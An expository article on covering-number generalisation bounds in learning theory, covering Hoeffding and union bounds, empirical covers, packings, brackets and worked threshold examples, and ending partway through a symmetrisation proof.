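# Covering-number generalisation bounds: how they are proved and when they become vacuous

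## Why good training results need a bound that holds for every predictor at once

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on its training data. Covering-number bounds are a classical family of such theorems. Their proofs approximate an infinite set of candidate predictors with a finite one, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the finite set's size. For large neural networks, the bounds are usually too large to be informative.

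### The quantities involved

An example $z=(x,y)$ pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with a label $y$, such as "cat". The theory assumes that the sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from an unknown probability distribution $D$, and that new examples also come from $D$. These assumptions can fail. The course notes *Machine Learning* (2025) give the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and is then used on tweets. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) points out that all of his results depend on independence, the one assumption in his framework that nobody can verify.

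A loss function $\ell(f,z)$ scores a predictor $f$ on one example. In classification the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Losses here lie between 0 and 1 unless the text gives another range. Two averages matter:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(f,z),\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f,z_i).$$

Nobody can observe the population risk $R(f)$, but anyone with the sample can compute the empirical risk $\hat R(f)$. Their difference $R(f)-\hat R(f)$ is the generalisation gap, and a large positive gap means that the predictor performs much better on the sample than on the population. The learner picks its predictor from a function class $F$, which must be fixed before anyone sees the data, such as all straight-line separators or all settings of the weights in one network design.

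### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose first that there is only one predictor and that it was in place before anyone drew the sample. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then independent random numbers with mean $R(f)$, and the situation is that of estimating a coin's bias from $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average can stray:

$$\Pr\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\ge \varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

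The proof turns the deviation into an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability on the left by

$$e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i}\big(R(f)-\ell(f,z_i)\big)\Big).$$

Because the examples are independent, the expectation is a product of $n$ factors. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, since the loss lies in an interval of length 1. Choosing $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ minimises the resulting bound, giving $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

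The same argument covers deviations in the other direction, so the two-sided probability is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\ln 40\approx 3.69$, and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000}\approx 0.014$. A predictor that errs on 8% of those examples has a population error between about 6.6% and 9.4%. The 95% confidence means that, over random draws of a sample of this size, the empirical risk falls within 0.014 of the true value at least 95% of the time. Halving this margin takes four times as many examples, and a loss with range $\Delta$ instead of 1 multiplies the margin by $\Delta$.

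This is the theory behind holding out a test set, and Langford treats it as the simplest bound. Its only further condition is that the learner chooses a predictor without knowledge of the test examples. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality. In Langford's example, a weather forecaster is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding puts the true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50, while the binomial calculation puts it between 0.30 and 0.47. The relative difference is far bigger when the error is near zero. If a predictor makes no errors on $n$ test examples, its population error is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, this bound is 0.0003, compared with 0.012 from one-sided Hoeffding.

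### Choosing and scoring with the same data

A learner picks its predictor after seeing the sample, and picks one that does well on it, so the calculation above no longer holds.

If 1,000 predictors guess at random, independently of each other, on 100 yes-or-no cases, each has a true accuracy of 50%. The number of correct answers for each has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. A given guesser gets 66 or more right with probability of about 0.0009, so roughly one in 1,000 does so, and the best score is typically about 66%. For a single fixed predictor and 100 examples, the two-sided 95% margin is 0.136. Wrongly applying that margin to the best guesser gives an interval from 52% to 80%, which excludes the true accuracy. With 1,000 guessers, an interval calculated this way for the best one misses its true accuracy about 96 times in 100, when it should miss at most 5 times in 100.

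*Machine Learning* explains the failure through exchangeability. If the predictor is fixed, swapping a sample example with a future one does not change the predictor. If the predictor is selected using the sample, the swap may change which one is selected, so the sample no longer fairly represents future data and the selected predictor's empirical risk is biased downwards.

The same notes give an extreme example. A school has $2n$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The function class contains all $2^{2n}$ mappings from IDs to "even" and "odd", and the sample consists of $n$ random draws of students. Some mapping fits the sample perfectly. But the sample covers at most half of the school, and no mapping can be expected to beat a coin toss on the other half, so the expected population error is at least 1/4 even though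 the training error is zero.

### The price of a finite class

The way out is to make a claim about all the candidates together, before the selection happens. Let $F$ contain $M$ predictors. Call a sample misleading for $f$ if $R(f)-\hat R(f)\ge\varepsilon$. By Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ for each $f$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the sample misleads about some member of $F$ with probability at most $Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to $\delta$ and solve. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

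$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since the inequality holds for every member, it holds for the one the learner returns, however the learner chose it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the two-sided version, which has $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two-sided bound is about 0.023, compared with 0.014 for a single predictor. For the 1,000 guessers and their 100 cases it is 0.23, or 23 points, which is well above the 16 points by which the best of them overshot.

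Finite classes do arise in practice. According to *Machine Learning*, most of them come from validation, where someone trains a number of models and keeps the one that scores best on a separate set. Someone who picks the best of 1,000 saved models using 10,000 validation examples should report its score with a margin of error of 0.023.

The margin depends on the number of predictors only through the logarithm of $M$. In the same example, it rises to 0.030 with a million predictors and 0.035 with a billion. Zhao reads the logarithm as a description length, since it takes $\log_2 M$ bits to name one member of the class, and a predictor describable in far fewer than $n$ bits is unlikely to match $n$ arbitrary labels. The bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows if some member of the class is always right and the learner returns one with no training errors. The population error is then at most $(\ln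 M+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, because a predictor with error above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For the 1,000 predictors and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.001.

The union bound is loose because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two predictors ever failed on the same sample. Two predictors that agree on almost every input fail on almost the same samples, yet the bound counts both failure probabilities in full.

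A finite class can still be too large for a useful bound, even though the margin depends only on the logarithm of its size. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), a paper on choosing the text prompt for a language model, considers a class of $V^L$ prompts, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $L$ the prompt length, and warns that this number is already large enough to make a bound useless when examples are few. For instance, prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have $\ln M\approx 216$. With 100 examples the margin is then about 1.05, which puts no constraint on an error rate. With 10,000 examples it falls to about 0.10.

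When $F$ is infinite, as it can be with just one real-valued parameter, $\ln M$ is infinite and the bound is useless. Dividing $\delta$ unevenly gives a finite bound for some infinite classes. Each predictor $f$ gets a share $\pi(f)$ of $\delta$, with the shares fixed before the data arrive and adding up to at most 1, and $\ln(1/\pi(f))$ replaces $\ln M$. This works for a countable class but not for a continuum, because only countably many predictors can have a share above zero.

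### Uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is the general name for what the union bound delivered. A class has the one-sided form at level $\varepsilon$ if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

$$\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

and the two-sided form if the same holds with the absolute value $|R(f)-\hat R(f)|$. The supremum is the largest gap in the class (or the least upper limit, where no largest exists). Glivenko and Cantelli proved an early result of this kind in 1933, for the empirical distribution function of a random variable, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis made the idea the centre of a theory of classification around 1970.

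One side is enough to cap the population risk of whatever the learner returns. Two sides also allow a comparison with the predictors it passed over. If $\hat f$ has the smallest empirical risk in $F$ and $f^*$ the smallest population risk, then

$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+\varepsilon\le\hat R(f^*)+\varepsilon\le R(f^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes the generalisation error of a learning algorithm from the uniform convergence bound for its class. The generalisation error is the smallest number that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is an upper bound on the gap of the predictor the algorithm outputs. The uniform convergence bound is the smallest number that, with the same probability, is an upper bound on the absolute gaps of all predictors in the class at once. The output belongs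 to the class, so the first number never exceeds the second, but it can be much smaller. For example, a learner might ignore its data and always return the same member of an enormous class. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds that predictor's gap by 0.012, while the largest gap in the class may be close to 1. A large uniform bound is therefore not evidence that the learned predictor does badly on new data.

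### Vacuous and merely loose

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what one knows without data. Nagarajan and Kolter count a bound on the error rate as non-vacuous if it is below 1, the largest possible error rate. A stricter standard, also in use, is that the bound must be below the error rate of random guessing, which is $1/2$ on balanced yes-or-no questions and $1-1/V$ with $V$ equally likely answers. A bound of 0.7 on a yes-or-no task meets only the first standard. The same is true of the finite-class bound for the birthday mappings, where $M=2^{2n}$ makes the margin about $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx 0.83$ for large $n$.

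Bounds for language models are compared with the loss from uniform guessing, because the usual loss has no maximum. That loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits per token, where $p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token, which is 15.62 bits for GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats a bound above this level as vacuous. It reports a bound of 12.12 bits for a version of GPT-2 trained in a heavily compressed form and a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits for the ordinary version. Yet the ordinary version had a loss of only 4.35 bits per token on validation data, compared with 10.53 for the compressed one, so a vacuous bound does not imply that the model predicts poorly.

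A loose bound is far above the true error but still rules out some higher error rates. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, bounded the error of networks with randomised weights on a two-class version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their bounds were between 16% and 22%, while held-out data gave bounds of around 3%. Although at least five times too high, their bounds still prove that the networks do better than random guessing. Many theorists had accepted vacuous bounds as qualitative explanations, but Dziugaite and Roy object that such bounds do not, on their own, logically establish that a network generalises.

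The held-out figure is tighter here, as it usually is, so nobody needs a training-set bound just to certify a finished network. Researchers hope such a bound will explain the result by relating the small generalisation gap to a property of the class or the learned predictor.

### A finite stand-in for an infinite class

Most function classes of interest are infinite, but many of their members are nearly the same, and the union bound's habit of charging for near-duplicates suggests a repair. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, starts from its simplest form. Suppose a finite set $F_\alpha$ contains, for every $f$ in $F$, a stand-in whose loss is within $\alpha$ of the loss of $f$ on every possible example. Swapping $f$ for its stand-in then moves the population risk by at most $\alpha$ and the empirical risk by at most $\alpha$. The union bound takes care of the stand-ins,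 and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sup_{f\in F}|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\le 2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F_\alpha|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a class has one real parameter between 0 and 1, and changing the parameter changes the loss on any example by at most the same amount. A grid of 500 values puts every parameter within 0.001 of a grid point. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is $0.002+0.022=0.024$, and it holds for all of the infinitely many predictors at once. But this approach needs a finite set of predictors such that every predictor in the class has nearly the same loss as some member of the set on every possible example. That condition is strict, and for many classes no finite set meets it.

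## Covering numbers measured on the data

Measuring the distance between predictors only on the sample can give a finite cover when measuring it over all possible inputs does not. Threshold classifiers on the real line, which output 1 for inputs up to some cut-off $t$ and 0 for larger ones, are a simple example. No finite set of thresholds comes close to all the others on every possible input, because two thresholds with different cut-offs, however near each other, disagree on the inputs in between. But if no sample point lies between the two cut-offs, the classifiers have the same empirical risk, and if one point in a thousand does, their empirical risks differ by at most 0.001.

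### Three distances on a sample

Fix $n$ points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, written $x_{1:n}$ for short. The empirical L1 distance between two functions is their average absolute difference on these points:

$$d_1(f,g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|.$$

This formula depends on each function $f$ only through its $n$ values $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)$, so a cover can consist of vectors instead of functions. A cover of $F$ at scale $\varepsilon$ is a finite set $V$ of vectors $v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ such that for every $f$ in $F$, some $v$ in $V$ satisfies $\frac1n\sum_i|f(x_i)-v_i|\le\varepsilon$. The covering number $N_1(\varepsilon,F,x_{1:n})$ is the size of the smallest such set, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Kakade uses this definition.

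Szepesvari and Liu (2023) point out in *Symmetrization Lemma* that $d_1$ is only a pseudometric, because two different functions have distance zero if they agree at every sample point. A finite set can therefore cover all the thresholds.

The points can also be whole examples $z_i$, and the functions can be losses. The empirical risks of two predictors then differ by at most the L1 distance between their losses, since the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. For binary predictors with the 0–1 loss, the losses differ exactly where the predictions do, so the predictors and their losses have covers of the same size.

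Two other distances are in common use, the empirical L2 distance and the maximum norm on the sample:

$$d_2(f,g)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad d_\infty(f,g)=\max_{i\le n}|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|.$$

They define $N_2$ and $N_\infty$ in the same way. To compare the three, write $a_i=|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|$. The average of the $a_i^2$ minus the square of the average $a_i$ is the variance of these $n$ numbers, which is never negative, so $d_1\le d_2$. No $a_i^2$ exceeds $d_\infty^2$, so neither does their average, and $d_2\le d_\infty$. A vector within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ in the maximum norm is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ in L2, and a vector within $\varepsilon$ in L2 is within $\varepsilon$ in L1. Every cover in a larger distance is a cover in a smaller one, which gives

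$$N_1(\varepsilon,F,x_{1:n})\le N_2(\varepsilon,F,x_{1:n})\le N_\infty(\varepsilon,F,x_{1:n}).$$

Without the division by $n$, the order of the distances reverses, because the sum of a vector's absolute entries is at least its Euclidean length, which is at least its largest absolute entry. Some papers use the unaveraged norms, and a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ there corresponds to an L2 distance of $\varepsilon$ here.

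A partial converse holds when all values lie between 0 and 1, because then $a_i^2\le a_i$ and so $d_2\le\sqrt{d_1}$. An L1 cover at scale $\varepsilon^2$, with its entries clipped to $[0,1]$, is therefore an L2 cover at scale $\varepsilon$. Any similar inequality for the maximum norm must depend on $n$, because two functions that differ by 1 at one data point and agree at the others have $d_1=1/n$ and $d_\infty=1$.

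On a sample of $n$ points, every class with values between 0 and 1 has a finite cover. At scale 0.05, each number in this range is within 0.05 of one of the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, so the $10^n$ vectors with these entries cover any such class, even in the maximum norm. But their entropy is $\ln 10^n \approx 2.3n$, and a finite class of that size gives a margin of $\sqrt{2.3n/(2n)}\approx 1.07$ at best, which is vacuous. A cover is useful only if its entropy is much smaller than $n$.

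### Counting the covers of thresholds

Take $n$ distinct points in increasing order. A cut-off to the left of them all gives all zeros, and as the cut-off moves right the points switch to 1 one at a time. This gives $n+1$ patterns, where pattern $k$ has ones at the first $k$ points and zeros after that. Patterns $j$ and $k$ disagree at $|j-k|$ points, so their distance is $|j-k|/n$ in L1 and $\sqrt{|j-k|/n}$ in L2. In the maximum norm it is 1 whenever $j\neq k$.

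Let $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. In L1, a pattern is within 0.05 of the 50 patterns on either side of it, so it covers 101 patterns, counting itself. The ten patterns numbered 50, 151, 252, ..., 959 cover all 1,001. Nine vectors cannot cover them all, even if the vectors are not patterns, because two patterns within 0.05 of the same vector are at most 0.1 apart. One vector therefore covers at most 101 patterns, and nine cover at most 909.

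In L2, patterns $j$ and $k$ are within 0.05 of each other when $\sqrt{|j-k|/1{,}000}\le0.05$, which means $|j-k|\le2.5$. Each pattern covers only itself and two neighbours on each side, so a cover made of patterns needs 201 members. The cover can be smaller if its members need not be patterns. Patterns 0 to 10 differ only at the first ten points, and the vector with the value 1/2 at those points and 0 elsewhere is at distance $\sqrt{10\cdot\tfrac14/1{,}000}=0.05$ from each of the eleven. Since $1{,}001=91\times11$, 91 such vectors cover the class.

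In the maximum norm, no vector is within 0.05 of two patterns, so the cover needs all 1,001.

With a million points instead of a thousand, the L1 cover still has ten members and the L2 cover made of patterns has 200, while the maximum-norm cover has 1,000,001. For large $n$, the L1 number is about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ and the L2 number is about $1/(2\varepsilon^2)$, so neither grows with $n$.

The gap arises because the distances weight a few large errors differently. At scale 0.05, a stand-in can be completely wrong on 5% of the points in L1, but on only 0.25% of them in L2, where a difference of 1 on a fraction $p$ of the points gives a distance of $\sqrt p$. In the maximum norm, it cannot be completely wrong on even one point. Being wrong on a fraction $p$ of the points changes an error rate by at most $p$, so the L1 distance requires no more precision than comparing error rates does.

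For this class the practical gain is modest, since bounds depend on the logarithm. The logarithms of 10, 201 and 1,001 are 2.3, 5.3 and 6.9, all tiny beside $n=1{,}000$. A much bigger change occurs between the sample and the whole line. There, as Wei (2024), in *Uniform LLN, VC Dimension and Applications*, notes, any two different thresholds are at maximum-norm distance 1, so the covering number is infinite at every scale below 1. (Wei's covers consist of thresholds. If any function may be a member, the constant 1/2 covers the class at scale 1/2, and the number is infinite below that.)

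### One sample, the worst sample and the unknown distribution

The number $N_1(\varepsilon,F,x_{1:n})$ depends on the sample and is therefore random. If all 1,000 points happen to coincide, thresholds produce just two patterns and a cover at scale 0.05 needs two vectors. To remove this dependence, theorists take the worst case over all samples of size $n$:

$$N_1(\varepsilon,F,n)=\sup_{x_{1:n}}N_1(\varepsilon,F,x_{1:n}).$$

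*On Solution Functions of Optimization* (2022) uses this quantity for classes of functions that map the parameters of an optimisation problem to its solution. For thresholds with $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the worst case is again ten, because repeated points only remove patterns from the list of 1,001, and the ten vectors that covered the full list still cover the rest. A worst-case number holds for every distribution and needs no data, but it can be far larger than the number on the actual sample, for instance when the inputs lie close to a few directions in a high-dimensional space.

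A cover that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ over the whole input space is at least as accurate on any sample, so the worst-case $N_\infty(\varepsilon,F,n)$ never exceeds the maximum-norm covering number over the whole space. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) uses this to replace the maximum-norm covering number with $N_\infty(\varepsilon,F,n)$ in its guarantees. For threshold functions, this replaces an infinite covering number with $n+1$.

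One can also measure distance under the distribution $D$, as $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}|f(x)-g(x)|$. For two thresholds, this is the probability that an input falls between their cut-offs. If no single input has positive probability, the thresholds at the 5th, 15th, …, 95th percentiles of $D$ form a cover at scale 0.05, again with ten members. This distance directly controls differences in population risk, but $D$ is unknown, and so are its percentiles.

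Anyone with the data can construct a cover on the sample, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample. It also depends on the sample, whereas the union bound needs a finite set fixed before the data are drawn. A proof of uniform convergence that uses such covers has to solve both problems.

### Packings, and covers from inside the class

A packing at scale $\varepsilon$ is a set of members of $F$ in which any two are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. The packing number $M(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the largest one. Packings are useful because a single packing proves that every cover must be large, and they satisfy

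$$M(2\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon)\le M(\varepsilon)$$

in any of the distances above. For the left inequality, two functions within $\varepsilon$ of the same vector are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so each member of a packing at scale $2\varepsilon$ needs a vector of its own. For the right one, take a largest packing at scale $\varepsilon$. If some function were more than $\varepsilon$ from all its members, one could add that function and get a larger packing, so the packing is itself a cover. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, gives this argument in full.

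The inequality and the vocabulary are older than learning theory. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, studied the logarithms of the covering and packing numbers, and Wellner (2005), in *Empirical Processes*, still calls the logarithm of the packing number the capacity. In an early application to pure mathematics, Kolmogorov and Vitushkin used entropy to show that some smooth functions of many variables cannot be built from comparably smooth functions of fewer variables.

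Definitions differ on whether the members of a cover must belong to $F$. A cover is called internal if they must and external if they need not. Kakade allows any vectors, while *On Solution Functions of Optimization* requires members of $F$, a definition it takes from Zhang's *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes* (2002). Every internal cover is also an external one, so the external covering number is never larger than the internal one. Replacing each vector of an external cover at scale $\varepsilon$ with a function in $F$ that it covers gives an internal cover at scale $2\varepsilon$. All four numbers for thresholds on 1,000 distinct points appear below.

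| Thresholds, $n=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | L1 | L2 | Maximum norm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest packing at scale 0.10 | 10 | 91 | 1,001 |
| Smallest external cover at scale 0.05 | 10 | 91 | 1,001 |
| Smallest internal cover at scale 0.05 | 10 | 201 | 1,001 |
| Largest packing at scale 0.05 | 20 | 334 | 1,001 |

Removing functions from a class can make its smallest internal cover larger, as Sutherland also mentions, because the removed functions may have been the good centres. This happens with thresholds if the 1,000 points take only 19 distinct values, 18 of them 51 times each and the last one 82 times. Thresholds then produce just 20 patterns, but any two are at least 0.051 apart in L1, so an internal cover at scale 0.05 needs all 20. Ten vectors still suffice if they need not come from the class. Internal and external covers differ by at most a factor of two in the scale, which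 rarely matters in a bound, but the difference can explain why two papers report different numbers for the same class.

### Brackets

A bracket is a pair of functions $l\le u$, and it contains every $f$ with $l(x)\le f(x)\le u(x)$ for all $x$. The bracketing number at scale $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of brackets of width $\|u-l\|\le\varepsilon$, in the chosen norm, that together contain the whole class. In theorems about sampling, this norm is usually an average under $D$.

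The midpoint of a bracket of width $2\varepsilon$ is within $\varepsilon$ of everything inside the bracket, so the covering number at $\varepsilon$ is at most the bracketing number at $2\varepsilon$. *Unlinked monotone regression* (2020) states this for every L$_p$ norm. The reverse inequality fails in general, because a function can be close to $g$ on average and still leave any narrow band around $g$ at a few inputs. This cannot happen in the maximum norm over the whole space, where any $f$ within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ lies between $g-\varepsilon$ and $g+\varepsilon$, which form a bracket of width $2\varepsilon$.

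Bracketing lies between maximum-norm covers and covers measured on the sample (empirical covers). Kakade observes that classification can have finite bracketing numbers where maximum-norm covers are infinite, and thresholds are an example. Cutting the line at the 10th, 20th, …, 90th percentiles of $D$ gives ten brackets of width 0.1, since every threshold lies between the thresholds at the two ends of its interval. Because $l\le f\le u$ holds at every input, a proof that uses brackets doesn't need empirical covers. However, the brackets depend on $D$, and for some classes they give weaker results. Szepesvari and Liu use empirical covers to get a better rate for linear classifiers in many dimensions.

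### Lipschitz functions

Thresholds have tiny covers because one number describes each of them. The 1-Lipschitz functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$, which satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)|\le|x-y|$, form a much larger class. No finite list of parameters describes them all, but they still have a finite cover in the maximum norm over the whole interval.

To build one, cut the interval into $1/\varepsilon$ cells of width $\varepsilon$. In each cell, round the value of $f$ at the midpoint to the nearest multiple of $\varepsilon$, and use the resulting step function as the stand-in. Within a cell, $f$ moves at most $\varepsilon/2$ away from its midpoint value, and rounding adds at most another $\varepsilon/2$, so the stand-in is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere. Neighbouring midpoints are $\varepsilon$ apart, so the rounded value goes up one step, goes down one step or stays the same. There are $1/\varepsilon+1$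 choices for the first cell and three for each later one, which gives

$$N_\infty\le\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+1\Big)\,3^{1/\varepsilon-1}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.05$ this is $21\times3^{19}$, or about 24 billion functions. The entropy is only 23.9.

A packing shows that the order $1/\varepsilon$ is right. We divide the interval into $m \approx 1/(2\varepsilon)$ cells, each slightly wider than $2\varepsilon$, and add a triangular bump of slope 1 to the constant function 1/2 in each cell, pointing either up or down. This gives $2^m$ functions, and any two of them are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart at the midpoint of some cell.

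On the cube $[0,1]^d$, with the distance between inputs measured by their largest coordinate difference, the same construction needs $\varepsilon^{-d}$ cells. Following a path through neighbouring cells again leaves three choices at each step, so the entropy is at most about $1.1\,\varepsilon^{-d}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound is 12 in one dimension, 111 in two and 11 billion in ten. The true entropy in ten dimensions is lower, but the packing with bumps shows it is at least $4^{10}\ln2$, or about 730,000.

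Smoothness can offset the effect of dimension on entropy. In *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions*, Clements (1963) cites Kolmogorov's general result that the entropy is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/(p+1)}$ for bounded functions on the $d$-dimensional cube whose derivatives up to order $p$ exist and whose derivatives of order $p$ are Lipschitz. When $d=10$ and $p=9$, the entropy is of order $1/\varepsilon$, the same as for Lipschitz functions on an interval, though with a different constant.

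Clements proved that using L1 distance does not change the order for Lipschitz functions, although it helped with thresholds. He measured L1 distance as an integral over the cube and started from functions made of small bumps with arbitrary signs. Two of these functions are close in L1 if they differ in only a few bumps, so the whole collection is no longer a packing. But only a small fraction of the collection lies close to any given member, so Clements could pick out a subset that is still exponentially large and whose members are all far apart. Lipschitz functions cannot differ sharply at a few isolated inputs, so it helps little that L1 tolerates such differences.

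Clements also considered bounded functions on $[0,1]$ that may jump but whose total variation (the sum of their rises and falls) stays within a fixed limit. If the limit is at least 1, this class contains every threshold function with its cut-off in the interval, so it has no finite cover in the maximum norm at small scales. In L1, its entropy is of order $1/\varepsilon$, the same as for Lipschitz functions.

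### Linear predictors with bounded weights

Let $f_w(x)=w\cdot x$, where the inputs have length at most 1 and the weight vector $w\in\mathbb{R}^d$ has length at most $B$. The predictors $f_w$ and $f_v$ differ by at most $\|w-v\|$ on any input, so a cover of the ball of weights is also a cover of the predictors in the maximum norm over all inputs.

Sutherland bounds the size of a cover of the ball by comparing volumes. In a largest packing of the ball at scale $\varepsilon<B$, the balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the members do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $B+\varepsilon/2$, so the packing has at most $(1+2B/\varepsilon)^d\le(3B/\varepsilon)^d$ members. Since a largest packing is also a cover, the entropy is at most $d\ln(3B/\varepsilon)$. A similar comparison shows that covering the ball takes at least $(B/\varepsilon)^d$ points, so growth with $d$ is unavoidable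 when covering the weights themselves.

The covering number of the predictors on a sample need not grow with the dimension $d$. Suppose the $n$ inputs are orthogonal and of length 1. A weight vector with $\|w\|\le B$ cannot produce large outputs on many of them at once, because $\sum_i(w\cdot x_i)^2\le\|w\|^2\le B^2$. The L2 distance on the sample between $f_w$ and the zero predictor is therefore at most $B/\sqrt n$. With $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the zero predictor covers the whole class once $n$ reaches 400, even if $d$ is a million.

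With fewer directions, the predictors are harder to cover. Suppose the sample consists of 100 orthogonal unit vectors, each repeated equally often. The L2 distance between two predictors is then the distance between their weights in these 100 directions, divided by 10. Covering the predictors at scale 0.05 therefore requires covering a 100-dimensional unit ball with balls of radius 0.5. This takes at least $2^{100}$ balls, so the entropy is at least 69. For general $B$ and $\varepsilon$, the same argument with $B^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ directions gives an entropy of at least $(\ln 2)\,B^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$, provided $d$ and $n$ are large enough.

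For arbitrary inputs of length at most 1, the entropy on the sample is at most of order $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, so this example is close to the worst case. Zhang compares two ways of proving such dimension-free bounds, one using Maurey's lemma, which approximates a predictor by an average of a few simple ones, and the other using limits on the number of mistakes an online learning algorithm can make. At $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the volume argument gives an entropy of $4.1d$, or 4.1 million for a million weights, while the dimension-free bound is of order 400 times a logarithm. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds $d\ln2$ to the volume bound but quadruples the dimension-free bound, so the volume argument gives the smaller cover in low dimensions or at very fine scales.

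## Proving uniform convergence with one L1 cover

A class can have a small L1 cover on a sample, but the union bound cannot use that cover directly. The proof below gets around this in seven steps, and the resulting bound depends on the class only through its L1 covering number. It concerns the loss class $G$, which contains the function $g(z)=\ell(f,z)$ for each predictor $f$ in $F$. Write $\mathbb{E}g$ for the population average of $g$ and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}g$ for its average over the sample. The quantity to bound is the largest gap in the class,

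$$\Phi(S)=\sup_{g\in G}\big(\mathbb{E}g-\hat{\mathbb{E}}g\big).$$

The usual plan, given in the notes *Rademacher complexity*, is to show that $\Phi$ stays close to its mean and to bound the mean by symmetrisation. Steps 3 to 6 bound the mean, and step 7 shows that $\Phi$ stays close to it.

### Step 1: a cover for every possible input

Suppose a finite set contains, for every $g$ in $G$, a stand-in $h$ that is within $\alpha$ of $g$ on every possible example. Split the gap of $g$ into three parts:

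$$\mathbb{E}g-\hat{\mathbb{E}}g=(\mathbb{E}g-\mathbb{E}h)+(\mathbb{E}h-\hat{\mathbb{E}}h)+(\hat{\mathbb{E}}h-\hat{\mathbb{E}}g).$$

As in the earlier bound for a one-parameter class, the first and third parts are each at most $\alpha$, and the union bound controls the second.

### Step 2: why a cover on the sample is not enough

If $h$ is close to $g$ only on the sample, the third part is still small but the first can be as large as 1. For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and $G$ contains the constant function 1 and every function that equals 1 at finitely many points and 0 elsewhere. For any sample, one of these functions equals 1 exactly at the sample points. Its empirical L1 distance from the constant function is 0, but its population average is 0 and the constant function's is 1.

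The union bound also fails for the second part, because Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to cover members chosen after seeing the data.

### Step 3: the ghost sample

Imagine a second sample $S'=(z'_1,\dots,z'_n)$, drawn from $D$ independently of the first. Nobody collects this ghost sample, which exists only in the proof. For any fixed $g$, its average over the ghost sample has mean $\mathbb{E}g$, so

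$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\Phi(S)=\mathbb{E}_S\sup_{g\in G}\mathbb{E}_{S'}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\big)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\big).$$

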